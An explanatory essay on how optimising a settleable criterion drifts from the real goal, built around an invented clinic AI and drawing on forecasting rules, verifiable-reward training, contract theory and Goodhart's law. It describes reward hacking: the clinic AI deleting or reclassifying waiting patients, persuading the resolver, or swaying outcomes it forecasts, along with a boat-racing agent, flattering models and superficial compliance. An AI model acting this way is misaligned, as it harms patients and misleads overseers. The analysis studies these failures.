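# When optimising a resolvable outcome criterion drifts from the intended goal

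## From a goal to a criterion that can be settled

When a person or organisation (the principal) gives a task to another person or an AI system (the agent), both need a way to tell when it is done. The intended goal is everything the principal wants, including what nobody wrote down. Because people can easily disagree about whether such a goal has been met, it is hard to base payment on. Principals therefore tend to replace it with a resolution criterion, a written test that somebody can settle as met or not met. The resolver is whoever or whatever applies the criterion to the facts, and the resolver's final verdict is the resolution. An agent can work hard to meet the criterion and still end up far from the goal. Drift is the growth of that gap as the agent optimises the criterion.

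### A clinic's waiting list

In an invented example, a clinic has 150 people on its waiting list in January, and its manager wants them to get care sooner. She gives the job to an AI system that can book appointments, write to patients, edit records and send messages to the local health authority. No official can rule on "get people care sooner", so she writes down a more specific criterion: "fewer than 100 names on the published list on 1 June". Somebody at the health authority will check the list that day and answer yes or no.

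People who write forecasting questions for a living make this translation all the time. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a website where the public forecasts events, ask question writers to define their terms, pick an authoritative source, think through edge cases and add a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also include the "Clairvoyance Test", which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and which asks whether a clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the criteria came true. The manager's wish fails this test because it leaves unclear what "sooner" is compared with and whether a phone call from a nurse counts as care. Her criterion passes or comes close, though it has no provision for what happens if no list appears on 1 June.

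Passing the test only means the question has an answer. Metaculus' example is "Will the US decline as a world power?", which the guidelines would break up into questions about the country's place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the size of the public debt. All of these can be settled, but a country could keep its place in the GDP rankings and still lose much of its influence.

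Limited staff time also favours questions that are easy to settle. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 "proto-questions", which were clear in general meaning but too loosely worded to settle, and then sharpen each one. Only 1,499, about one in nine, passed the filters. The filters also removed dull questions and duplicates, so that figure understates how often a vague goal can be turned into a question that can be settled, but questions did have to be easy to settle to pass.

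### Where drift gets in

The clinic case is clearer if we separate four things. The goal is that patients get care sooner, and the criterion is the sentence about 100 names. The facts are what the list shows on 1 June and what has happened to the patients. The verdict is the official's ruling. If the AI simply treats people, the facts meet both the goal and the criterion, and the official rules accordingly, but the AI has other options.

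| What the AI does | Do patients get care sooner? | Names on the list, 1 June | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges treatment for 60 patients | Yes | 90 | Yes |
| Deletes 60 people who still need care | No | 90 | Yes |
| Moves everyone with a booked date to a second list, arguing that they are no longer "waiting" | No | 85 | Yes, if the official accepts the reading |
| Gets the clinic to stop publishing the list | No | No list | Annulled |
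| Persuades the official that 112 is close enough | No | 112 | Yes |

Moving people to a second list exploits the wording. The manager never said who counts as waiting, and the AI's reading isn't absurd, because a patient with a booked date is arguably in a different position from one without. Every criterion has gaps like this, which is why economists speak of incomplete contracts.

Stopping publication works by getting the question annulled, which means ruled to have no valid answer. An AI heading for 130 names and a penalty would do better with an annulment. But annulments also happen by accident. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that a question that depends on one media outlet has no clear answer if the outlet closes and the author named no fallback. A human expert who checked 100 of the questions generated by Bosse and colleagues found three that needed annulling,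 all because the data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. It can therefore be hard to tell from the outside whether a list disappeared because of a software failure or because someone wanted it gone.

The official is the resolver, so persuading her that 112 is good enough would change the verdict without any change to the patients or the list.

Deleting names is a different case because the official's ruling is correct, since the list really does have 90 names on it. The AI has acted on the measured event itself, and the only failure is that the list no longer matches the patients. The manager can't just forbid deletions, because some people on the list will have died, moved away or had the operation elsewhere, and their names should be removed. Whether a deletion is honest depends on facts about the patient that the criterion leaves out.

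Real hospitals have had this problem. The National Audit Office, in *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists*, examined nine trusts (hospital organisations in Britain's public health service) that had improperly altered their lists. Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001) reported that about 6,000 patients were affected. Junior staff made some of the changes by following an established but incorrect procedure, and other changes were deliberate.

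England's present waiting list is harder to interpret. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that in May 2025 hospitals completed 86 "pathways" (a pathway is one referral's route to treatment) for every 100 new referrals. The list should have grown, but it fell by 29,814 that month because of "unreported removals", entries that left the list without appearing as completed. These averaged about 245,000 a month over the two preceding financial years. During 2025–26 the government was also paying for "validation", checking the list for entries that shouldn't be there. Ministers' answers, collected by the opposition politician Stuart Andrew (2026), put the payments at 33 pounds for each "clock stop" above an agreed baseline, and 32.5 million pounds over the year. A clock stops when treatment starts, but also when a patient declines treatment or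 dies.

That looks bad, but it is far from proof that hospitals gamed the list. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) reports that unreported removals made up a larger share of all removals before the pandemic (17%) than they have since 2021 (14%), and that many are completed cases that staff recorded too late for the monthly return. At least 73% of the unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or hospital activity. Among the minority with a recorded reason, 49% had started treatment, almost the same share as for ordinary completed pathways. The Office for Statistics Regulation, answering Andrew's letter, concluded that the published figures still don't clearly separate patients who were treated from patients removed without treatment. So a fall in the list alone can't establish that hospitals treated more patients or that they gamed it.

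### Why principals accept the substitute

The clinic manager presumably knows that she doesn't care about names on a list for their own sake. She accepts the criterion because a stranger can check it in a minute, and she can tie a payment to it without trusting the AI's account of how things went. If she were training the AI, she could also use the answer as a reward signal, thousands of times. Entire institutions are now built around questions of this form.

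Prediction markets attach money to resolvable criteria. A "Yes" contract usually pays 1 dollar if the event is ruled to have happened and nothing otherwise. The Congressional Research Service explains in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) that a price of 60 cents is commonly read as suggesting a 60% chance. Exchanges registered with the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, when trading on them passed 25 billion dollars, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Strictly, traders are buying a claim on the ruling. Kota (2026) notes in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that a market's correctness depends on the process that turns real-world outcomes into a final result. Polymarket,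 a large market on which disputed outcomes can go to a vote of token holders, tells its users to read the rules before trading, since the title only describes the question and the rules decide it. Making those rules more precise doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the title. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argued that the more precisely an author specifies the criteria, the more likely they are to differ from the question people wanted answered.

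On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people state probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site scores them once the question resolves. Most Metaculus questions take the form "Will X happen by Y?", and normally only the site's administrators can resolve them. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can, so that forecasters don't lose points for reading it carefully. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Neither counts towards anyone's score. Metaculus also acknowledges that a named source may be a stand-in. A question about US COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC" (the public health agency) is meant to be about the actual number of deaths, with the agency's count serving as a good enough approximation.

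AI developers use settled outcomes to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a task, and a program called a verifier returns 1 for each attempt it judges correct and 0 for the rest. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the model moving, over many rounds, toward solutions that pass the verifiers. The main alternative to a verifier is a second model trained to imitate human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, prefers a verifier wherever one is possible, because it gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and is harder to game. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, however, that checkable rewards, even where they exist, usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

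A small formal condition makes the gap visible. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training agents that operate computer programs, requires every training task to come with a verifier $R$ such that

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0)=0,\qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*)=1,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a reference example of the finished job. The clinic's criterion meets this condition easily: it returns 0 for the January list of 150 and 1 for the list of 90 that honest treatment would produce. It also returns 1 for the list of 90 that deletion would produce. The developers of UI-Mate added a separate stage for this reason, in which they ask whether the verifier faithfully captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference example.

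### The Brier score

Yes-or-no rewards are too coarse for forecasts, since a person who said 70% wasn't simply right or wrong. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a reward, and a common one is the Brier score. Write $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the ruling, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score on a single question is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

and lower is better. Somebody who says 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the mark of an unskilled predictor.

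Suppose a forecaster with no connection to the clinic thinks there is a 70% chance that the official will rule yes. If she says 0.7, her expected score is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. If she says 0.9 in order to look decisive, it is $0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.81=0.25$, no better than saying 50%. More generally, if her real belief is $q$, she expects

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Nothing she says can change the last term. The squared term is zero only when $p=q$, so her best policy is to state what she believes. Formulas with this property are strictly proper scoring rules, and plenty of reasonable-looking formulas lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a reward equal to the probability the forecaster put on whatever happened. Under that rule the same forecaster would expect 0.58 for honestly saying 70% and 0.70 for claiming to be certain. (Metaculus itself uses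 a logarithmic score, which is proper.)

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model with the negative Brier score, $-(p-y)^2$, as its reward. They first used 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before each forecast date, and then 100,000 machine-written questions. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs of their best version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market prices. *AlphaBet* (2026) builds on the idea by training forecasting agents with the same reward.

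When Turtel and colleagues trained their model with a standard algorithm and no safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts fell within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. The reward formula was proper, meaning that honest probabilities earned the highest expected reward, but the algorithm rescaled the rewards on each question by their spread. This shrank the heavy penalty for a rare, confident miss, so the rewards used in training favoured honest forecasts less clearly. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the share of forecasts near 0 or 100% dropped to 7.9%.

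The argument for honest probabilities also assumes that $q$ is fixed, meaning that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. The leftover term $q(1-q)$, which is 0.21 in the example, shrinks to zero as the outcome becomes certain in either direction. Unlike an outsider, the clinic's AI can reduce this term by influencing the outcome. If the manager scored the AI on its own forecast, it could earn a perfect score by forecasting 100% and deleting names, or by forecasting 0% and cancelling enough appointments to keep the list long. Metaculus' question-writing guidelines address this problem by asking authors to imagine stakes high enough to tempt somebody to interfere with the event, and generally to avoid the question if the interference would be illegal or harmful.

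## Why no criterion covers every case

The clinic manager could try to close these loopholes by defining "waiting", spelling out which deletions are allowed, and naming a second source in case the list doesn't appear. If she could do this for every case, she would have what economists call a complete contingent contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, define this as an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, even an agent that cared only about the reward would do what the principal wants.

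Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, write a complete contract as a function $f$ that picks an action for each state, with

$$f(\theta)\in A_\theta\quad\text{for every state }\theta,$$

where $A_\theta$ is the set of actions that are possible in state $\theta$. The hard part is "every". If only 20 yes-or-no facts about the clinic mattered, there would already be 1,048,576 states. The manager could cover many of them with a single rule, but she would have to know beforehand that the rule suited them all.

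Hart (2017), in the Nobel lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes real contracts as poorly worded, ambiguous and missing important things. Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties presumably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

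### Why people leave things out

Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) lists three standard explanations for why contracts are incomplete: people can't foresee every case, writing every case down costs too much, and courts have to be able to understand and check the terms.

People can foresee a kind of problem without knowing which form it will take. Hart describes a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years. The plant's owner knows from the start that the coal should be pure, but there are many possible impurities, and nobody can tell which will matter. Ten years later, it turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be entitled to deliver it.

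Drafters leave other gaps because filling them isn't worth the money. Suppose a clause would cost 300 dollars in legal fees and protect against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000 dollars. The expected loss is only 50 dollars, so it makes sense to leave the clause out. But the chance could be far higher than one in a thousand if the other party would profit from the gap and can cause the event.

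An extra clause can make a contract worse even if drafting it is free, because the clause also has to be enforced. Enforcement may require expensive evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that complicated contracts also give the parties more to dispute and the court more chances to make a mistake.

Even a detailed contract can leave out important matters, as private prisons show. According to Hart, the contracts that American governments sign with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work, education and recreation. In work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, he argued that these contracts are still significantly incomplete on the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff, both of which are important. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who may not know how to handle a violent situation. Hart cites some evidence that private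 prisons are more violent than public ones.

### What the parties can see and what they can prove

A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the contract. Much of what principals care about is observable but not verifiable.

Tirole uses the example of a research unit working for a company. Once the research is finished, both know whether it has produced anything of value to the company, but a judge may not be able to tell. If the contract promises the researchers a payment for "a useful invention", the company can deny that a useful invention is useful, and the researchers can insist that a useless one is valuable.

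Tirole thinks this helps explain why we have patents. In principle, a government could do better than granting a monopoly by paying inventors a prize equal to the social value of their invention and letting everyone use it cheaply. But it is difficult to describe in advance what would make an invention valuable, and people don't trust a judge to value it afterwards. The judge might be incompetent, have little reason to learn the facts, or collude with the inventor. A patent avoids the valuation, although somebody still has to define how much it covers.

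The clinic has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a nurse phones a patient and sorts out the complaint during the call. The manager, who was in the room, knows the patient got care, but the official at the health authority sees only the published list. The manager can't tie the AI's reward to "calls that helped", because the official can't check which ones did. She could tie it to the number of calls, which the phone company's records would prove, but then the AI could earn the reward with calls that help nobody.

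A resolvable criterion can use only verifiable facts, so anything else the principal cares about has to be represented by a verifiable stand-in. The resolver partly determines how good that stand-in needs to be. A doctor with a week to read patients' files could verify much more than an official with a minute to look at a list, but she would cost much more.

### Gaps left on purpose

People also leave gaps in contracts that they could have filled. If they expect to know more later, it can be better to write a simple contract now and renegotiate. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* describes this as a common choice that relies on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity more than on courts. The parties may also expect a judge or arbitrator, who will have better information by then, to fill the gap if there is a dispute.

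Governments give some agencies broad mandates. Tirole notes that the US State Department's mandate is to promote the country's "long-range security and well-being", and that utility regulators have to set "just and reasonable" rates. Neither mandate lists contingencies. Metaculus would reject both as forecasting questions, and for its purposes that would be right. But the vagueness lets officials respond to events that the legislators didn't foresee, and they lose some of that freedom when a principal turns the mandate into a number. The mandate also becomes harder to renegotiate. Once traders have staked money on a question, almost any change to its wording takes money from some of them and gives it to others.

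Some gaps are strategic. A party who knows about a likely problem may keep quiet because asking for a clause about it would reveal the problem. Parties may also leave out a term they could easily enforce to keep some leverage over things they can't enforce, which economists call strategic ambiguity. For example, an employer who can prove how many hours somebody worked, but not how carefully, might leave the hours unspecified so that she can cut them if the work is careless.

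### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that designers of AI systems are in much the same position as people drafting contracts. A designer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and hopes that high scores will go with good behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons rewards are misspecified, roughly as follows.

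| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| People can't think of every contingency | Designers can't either, so they overlook harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe the fact clearly or prove it to a court | Nobody knows how to make a system learn from the reward they would like to use |
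| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| A third party will fill gaps if there is a dispute | A third party will fill gaps |
| The parties behave strategically | Designers withhold information from the system on purpose, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

Their conclusion is that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The designers didn't anticipate that it could score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race. That particular mistake was avoidable, and somebody who had seen it once could have rewarded finishing instead. The claim is about what happens across many tasks, and the support for it is an argument plus examples, with no measurement of how often rewards go wrong. I̶t̶

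 is strongest for the first three rows of the table, since the later ones describe choices that a designer could make differently.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies the same idea to language models. It treats the model's action together with a reward function $r(x,y)$ as the contract, where $x$ is the user's prompt and $y$ is the model's response. Because $r$ depends only on the prompt and response, it can't directly reflect anything else, such as whether a patient who followed the model's advice got better. One consequence the paper mentions is that a model trained to be helpful may learn to write long answers because the reward function scores them highly, even when the extra length helps nobody.

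Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge an obvious weakness in their analogy. An employee has her own interests, so the contract has to give her a reason to serve her employer's. An AI system's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the two goals should match and no such incentive is needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the system gets the *stated* reward, which may differ from what the designer values. Once training has begun, any difference puts the system and the designer in a strategic relation, in which each does well by its own standard even at the other's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for hypothetical systems that would rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people.

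I think this reply works for the problem of drift.

A reward for a shorter list is enough to give the clinic's AI an incentive to delete patients, even if it had none before. Other parts of contract theory apply less well to AI. An employee can turn down a job or demand something in return for accepting new terms, but a developer can normally change an AI system's reward without its consent. Stańczak and colleagues describe a model as implicitly "rejecting" a contract when its training fails to converge on the desired output, which is a very loose use of the word.

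The reply also assumes that a trained system pursues the reward it was trained on. Stańczak and colleagues mention models that comply superficially with a training objective without adopting the intended goals. Such a system would be more like the employee, because it would have aims that nobody had written into its reward.

### Contracting around what nobody can describe

Economists disagree about whether unforeseen events explain why contracts are incomplete. Maskin and Tirole argued that they don't in most standard models. In those models, people can't describe future events but can still work out how much they stand to gain or lose, since otherwise they couldn't decide what to invest. If people can foresee their payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

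In their simplest example, a buyer will need one particular good that nobody can describe yet. Under the contract, the seller describes a good when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it and pays the agreed price or rejects it and pays nothing. A seller who offers something useless gets nothing, so the contract doesn't need to describe the good in advance.

This works because payment depends on the buyer's own decision, and the buyer knows what the good is worth to her. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the relevant facts by the end, though they conjecture that their result would hold without this assumption. But the clinic manager might not have noticed that the AI had deleted 60 patients, in which case she would accept its work and pay.

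A more elaborate version can reveal facts that are observable but not verifiable. In Hart's account, the owner of the power plant pays the mine's manager an amount that depends on her costs, which both know but no court can check. Suppose her true cost is 40 dollars a tonne and she claims 60. The plant's owner can challenge the claim and put the cost at 40. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply coal at 50, halfway between the two figures. If she accepts, she must have been lying, because at a cost of 60 she would lose money, and the plant's owner receives the fine. If she refuses, the challenge was wrong, and the plant's owner must pay a fine as well. Fully rational parties would foresee this, so the manager would state her true cost and nobody would pay a fine. The court would only need to check what each party announced and whether the manager took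 the offer.

Maskin (2002) sums up the "irrelevance theorem" in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*: if the parties can assign probabilities to their future payoffs, they are no worse off for being unable to describe the physical events. He adds that contracts can still be incomplete, because facts the parties can't verify may limit what they can achieve.

Much of the debate since then has been about renegotiation. Suppose the invention from Tirole's research unit is worth 100,000 dollars to the company, which has promised to pay 80,000 if it accepts. The company could refuse, pretend that the invention is useless, and then bargain for it again. If the two sides split the gains equally, it would pay only 50,000. Tirole shows that when the parties can renegotiate, no contract, however clever, can secure the researchers more than half of the value in this case. Fines run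 into a similar problem, because two parties who are about to hand money to an outsider would both prefer to cancel the contract and share the money.

Hart and John Moore based their reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), on this kind of renegotiation. Maskin and Tirole answered that the parties could register their contract publicly and promise a large payment to whichever of them reveals a second, secret agreement. They also proposed replacing the fine with a gamble. In Maskin's version, the party at fault is equally likely to pay or receive a large sum. The other side gains nothing on average, but anybody who dislikes risk would try hard to avoid the gamble.

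Another objection is that arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge among the parties can stop mechanisms of this kind from producing the truth, as Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation (2016)*, a Bank of England working paper, counters that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and so considers a narrower class of departures.

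The original mechanism has performed poorly in experiments even without such uncertainty. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) found that it failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases when buyers and sellers had perfect information about the good's value. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) traced these failures to the large fines, which provoke people into retaliating against legitimate challenges. In the coal example, a manager caught lying might angrily refuse the offer of 50, giving up 10 dollars a tonne to punish the plant's owner. When the researchers redesigned the mechanism to account for retaliation, they got high rates of truth-telling.

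Hart's own objection is simpler. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their paper, he knew of nobody who had used such a mechanism. He concluded that people aren't fully rational and that the theory should stop assuming they are. The two sides disagree less here than the argument suggests, since Maskin and Tirole never proposed their mechanisms for practical use, and Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs.

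The theorem also has an exception that matters for resolution criteria. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Neither he nor the buyer cares about the colour, but it is perfect evidence of effort, so the ideal contract pays for blue widgets. If nobody foresees the colours, the parties can't recover this contract later, because offers and challenges reveal only what people care about. Maskin and Tirole accept that such performance measures have to be described in advance. The number of names on a waiting list is one of these measures, since the manager values it only as evidence about patients. She can therefore choose only among the measures she thinks of before the work begins.

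## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Once the clinic manager has chosen a measure, she still has to decide how much should depend on it. Bigger rewards normally lead to more work. But Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when a job has several parts and a manager can measure only some of them, a bigger reward can leave her worse off, and it may be best to offer no reward.

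### Paying for one part of a job

Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't cover, to make time for the basic skills that they did. (One ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave her geography classes the answers to the state test.)

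Suppose a teacher spends effort $t_1$ on basic skills and $t_2$ on higher-level thinking, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The school can measure only basic skills and pays $\alpha$ for each unit. If the measure is perfectly accurate, and the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching, the best rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more of each kind of teaching is worth to the school. $C_{12}$ measures how much extra work on one makes work on the other harder, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly higher-level teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The second term is the value the school loses when the teacher shifts effort away from higher-level thinking. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, this loss can cancel out all of $B_1$, so the best bonus is zero even though the measure is perfect. If work on one task makes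 the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the school should pay more than $B_1$.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home renovation example, the homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether he attends to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and will divide them however she asks. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, he spends every hour on speed because it now pays better than detail. Her best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

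This result depends on the contractor being indifferent between the two kinds of work when there is no bonus. A contractor who took pride in careful work would abandon it only for a larger bonus. The result also depends on the contractor being willing to work without a bonus, since otherwise he would do nothing for a fixed wage.

Baker (1992) concluded in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that when an agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally fails to produce the best possible behaviour, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How badly it fails depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Suppose the clinic's AI earns a reward for each name that leaves the list, and it can see which patients are quick to treat. It might treat ten people with minor complaints before one person who urgently needs surgery, without falsifying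 any removal. Short lists might even have gone with healthy patients in past records, but that wouldn't help if the easiest ways to shorten the list did the least for patients' health.

### An agent with mixed motives

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI. The quality of the system's work has $N$ dimensions, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them. The principal values dimension $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$. The agent divides a limited budget of effort as if it valued the dimensions at

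$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the score. The rest comes from the principal's values, which the agent has taken on.

Suppose the principal values two dimensions equally, at 1 each, but only the first is scored, with $r=1$. The output on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1. The agent then maximises $\sqrt{e_1}+(1-\lambda)\sqrt{e_2}$, so it divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. At $\lambda=0.5$ the weights are 1 and 0.5, their squares are 1 and 0.25, and the effort splits 0.8 to 0.2. The principal gets $\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2}=1.34$, compared with 1.41 from an even split.

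| $\lambda$ | Effort on the scored dimension | Effort on the unscored dimension | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 17% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 29% |

If the agent's effort budget doubles instead, the split stays the same and both dimensions improve. At $\lambda=0.8$ the principal would get 1.66, which is more than a perfectly motivated agent could produce with the original budget. So in this model a more capable agent is still good for the principal, even though the shortfall from the best possible result grows in absolute terms. Wang and Huang conjecture that this stops being true once an agent is capable enough to gain by making its own work harder to evaluate.

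They describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that holds whatever alignment method the developer uses, but their proof is narrower. It compares each $\tilde w_i$ with $w_i$ and finds that the ratio is $1-\lambda$ for every unscored dimension and higher for every scored one, so effort moves towards what the evaluation covers. This step requires $\lambda>0$, because at $\lambda=0$ the ratio is 1 everywhere and nothing is distorted, however little the evaluation covers. The theorem therefore shows that a motivational gap leads to distortion, but not that the gap must exist.

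Wang and Huang argue in their defence that an agent that didn't respond to evaluation couldn't be trained at all. That is true, but a system could respond to evaluation during training and end up wanting what the evaluators wanted. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Wang and Huang themselves suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

Wang and Huang also propose using the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$ to predict, before deployment, where an agent will go wrong. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers can't easily tell a pleasant falsehood from an unwelcome truth, the ratio will be higher for pleasing users than for accuracy, and the model will flatter. Ranking dimensions by this ratio is useful, but Wang and Huang also claim that a scored dimension with a ratio below 1 gets too little effort, and the worked example contradicts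 this. If $r$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the scored dimension has a ratio of 0.95 but gets 78% of the effort when it should get 50%.

### Do more tools mean less coverage?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because each tool can interact with the others. An agent that can read records and send letters might do both correctly and still send a letter based on the wrong record. With $T$ tools, they assume at least

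$$N(T)=T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions of quality, where $\alpha$ (unrelated to the teacher's bonus) is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who could afford five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions in the first case and 10% in the second. In general, coverage falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think budgets normally do, because connecting one more tool costs about the same each time, while testing it against all the existing tools costs more and more.

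The weak point is the assumption that $\alpha$ stays constant as the number of tools grows. The justification is that tools which never interacted would be no better together than apart. This rules out $\alpha=0$, but not a fraction that shrinks with each added tool. If each tool interacted with only five others, 100 tools would give 350 dimensions, and five checks per tool would be more than enough.

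Their next step, from low coverage to severe distortion, also fails as stated. It assumes, without proof, that distortion always rises as coverage falls. In a version of the worked example with many equally valued dimensions, and with $\lambda=0.5$ and $r=1$ on each scored one, the principal loses 5% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 3.5% when it covers a tenth and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The loss shrinks because scoring fewer dimensions gives the agent less incentive to depart from the principal's values. If the developer instead keeps the total reward constant and concentrates it on fewer dimensions, the loss rises to 45% at a tenth and 80% at a hundredth. So low coverage is most dangerous when a great deal depends on the few dimensions that the evaluation covers.

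An evaluator could also give one overall score for everything the agent did. If that score equalled the principal's true value, an agent maximising it would do exactly what she wanted, even though Wang and Huang count it as covering a single dimension because the agent receives only one number. The outcome therefore depends on how well the score weighs the dimensions against each other.

### Choosing the highest score

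The agent can also widen the gap without dividing its effort, just by searching through more options and taking the one with the highest score. Researchers have studied Goodhart's law most precisely in this setting. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

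Suppose the clinic's AI draws up 1,000 plans and a program scores each one. The score is $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is how much the plan would help patients and $\xi$ is the program's error. Let $G$ and $\xi$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 4.6 on average.

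How much of that is real? *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula which, when both means are zero, becomes

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}.$$

Here the two variances are equal, so half the score is error and the plan's true value is about 2.3. If the AI had drawn up only 10 plans, the winner would have had a score of about 2.2 and a true value of 1.1. With a million plans, it would have had a score of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. The gap between score and true value triples from the smallest search to the largest, but the chosen plan also keeps getting better.

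*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this "regressional Goodhart" and considers it the easiest kind to deal with, because the principal can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In the example, she would halve every score, which would spare her the disappointment but wouldn't change which plan came first.

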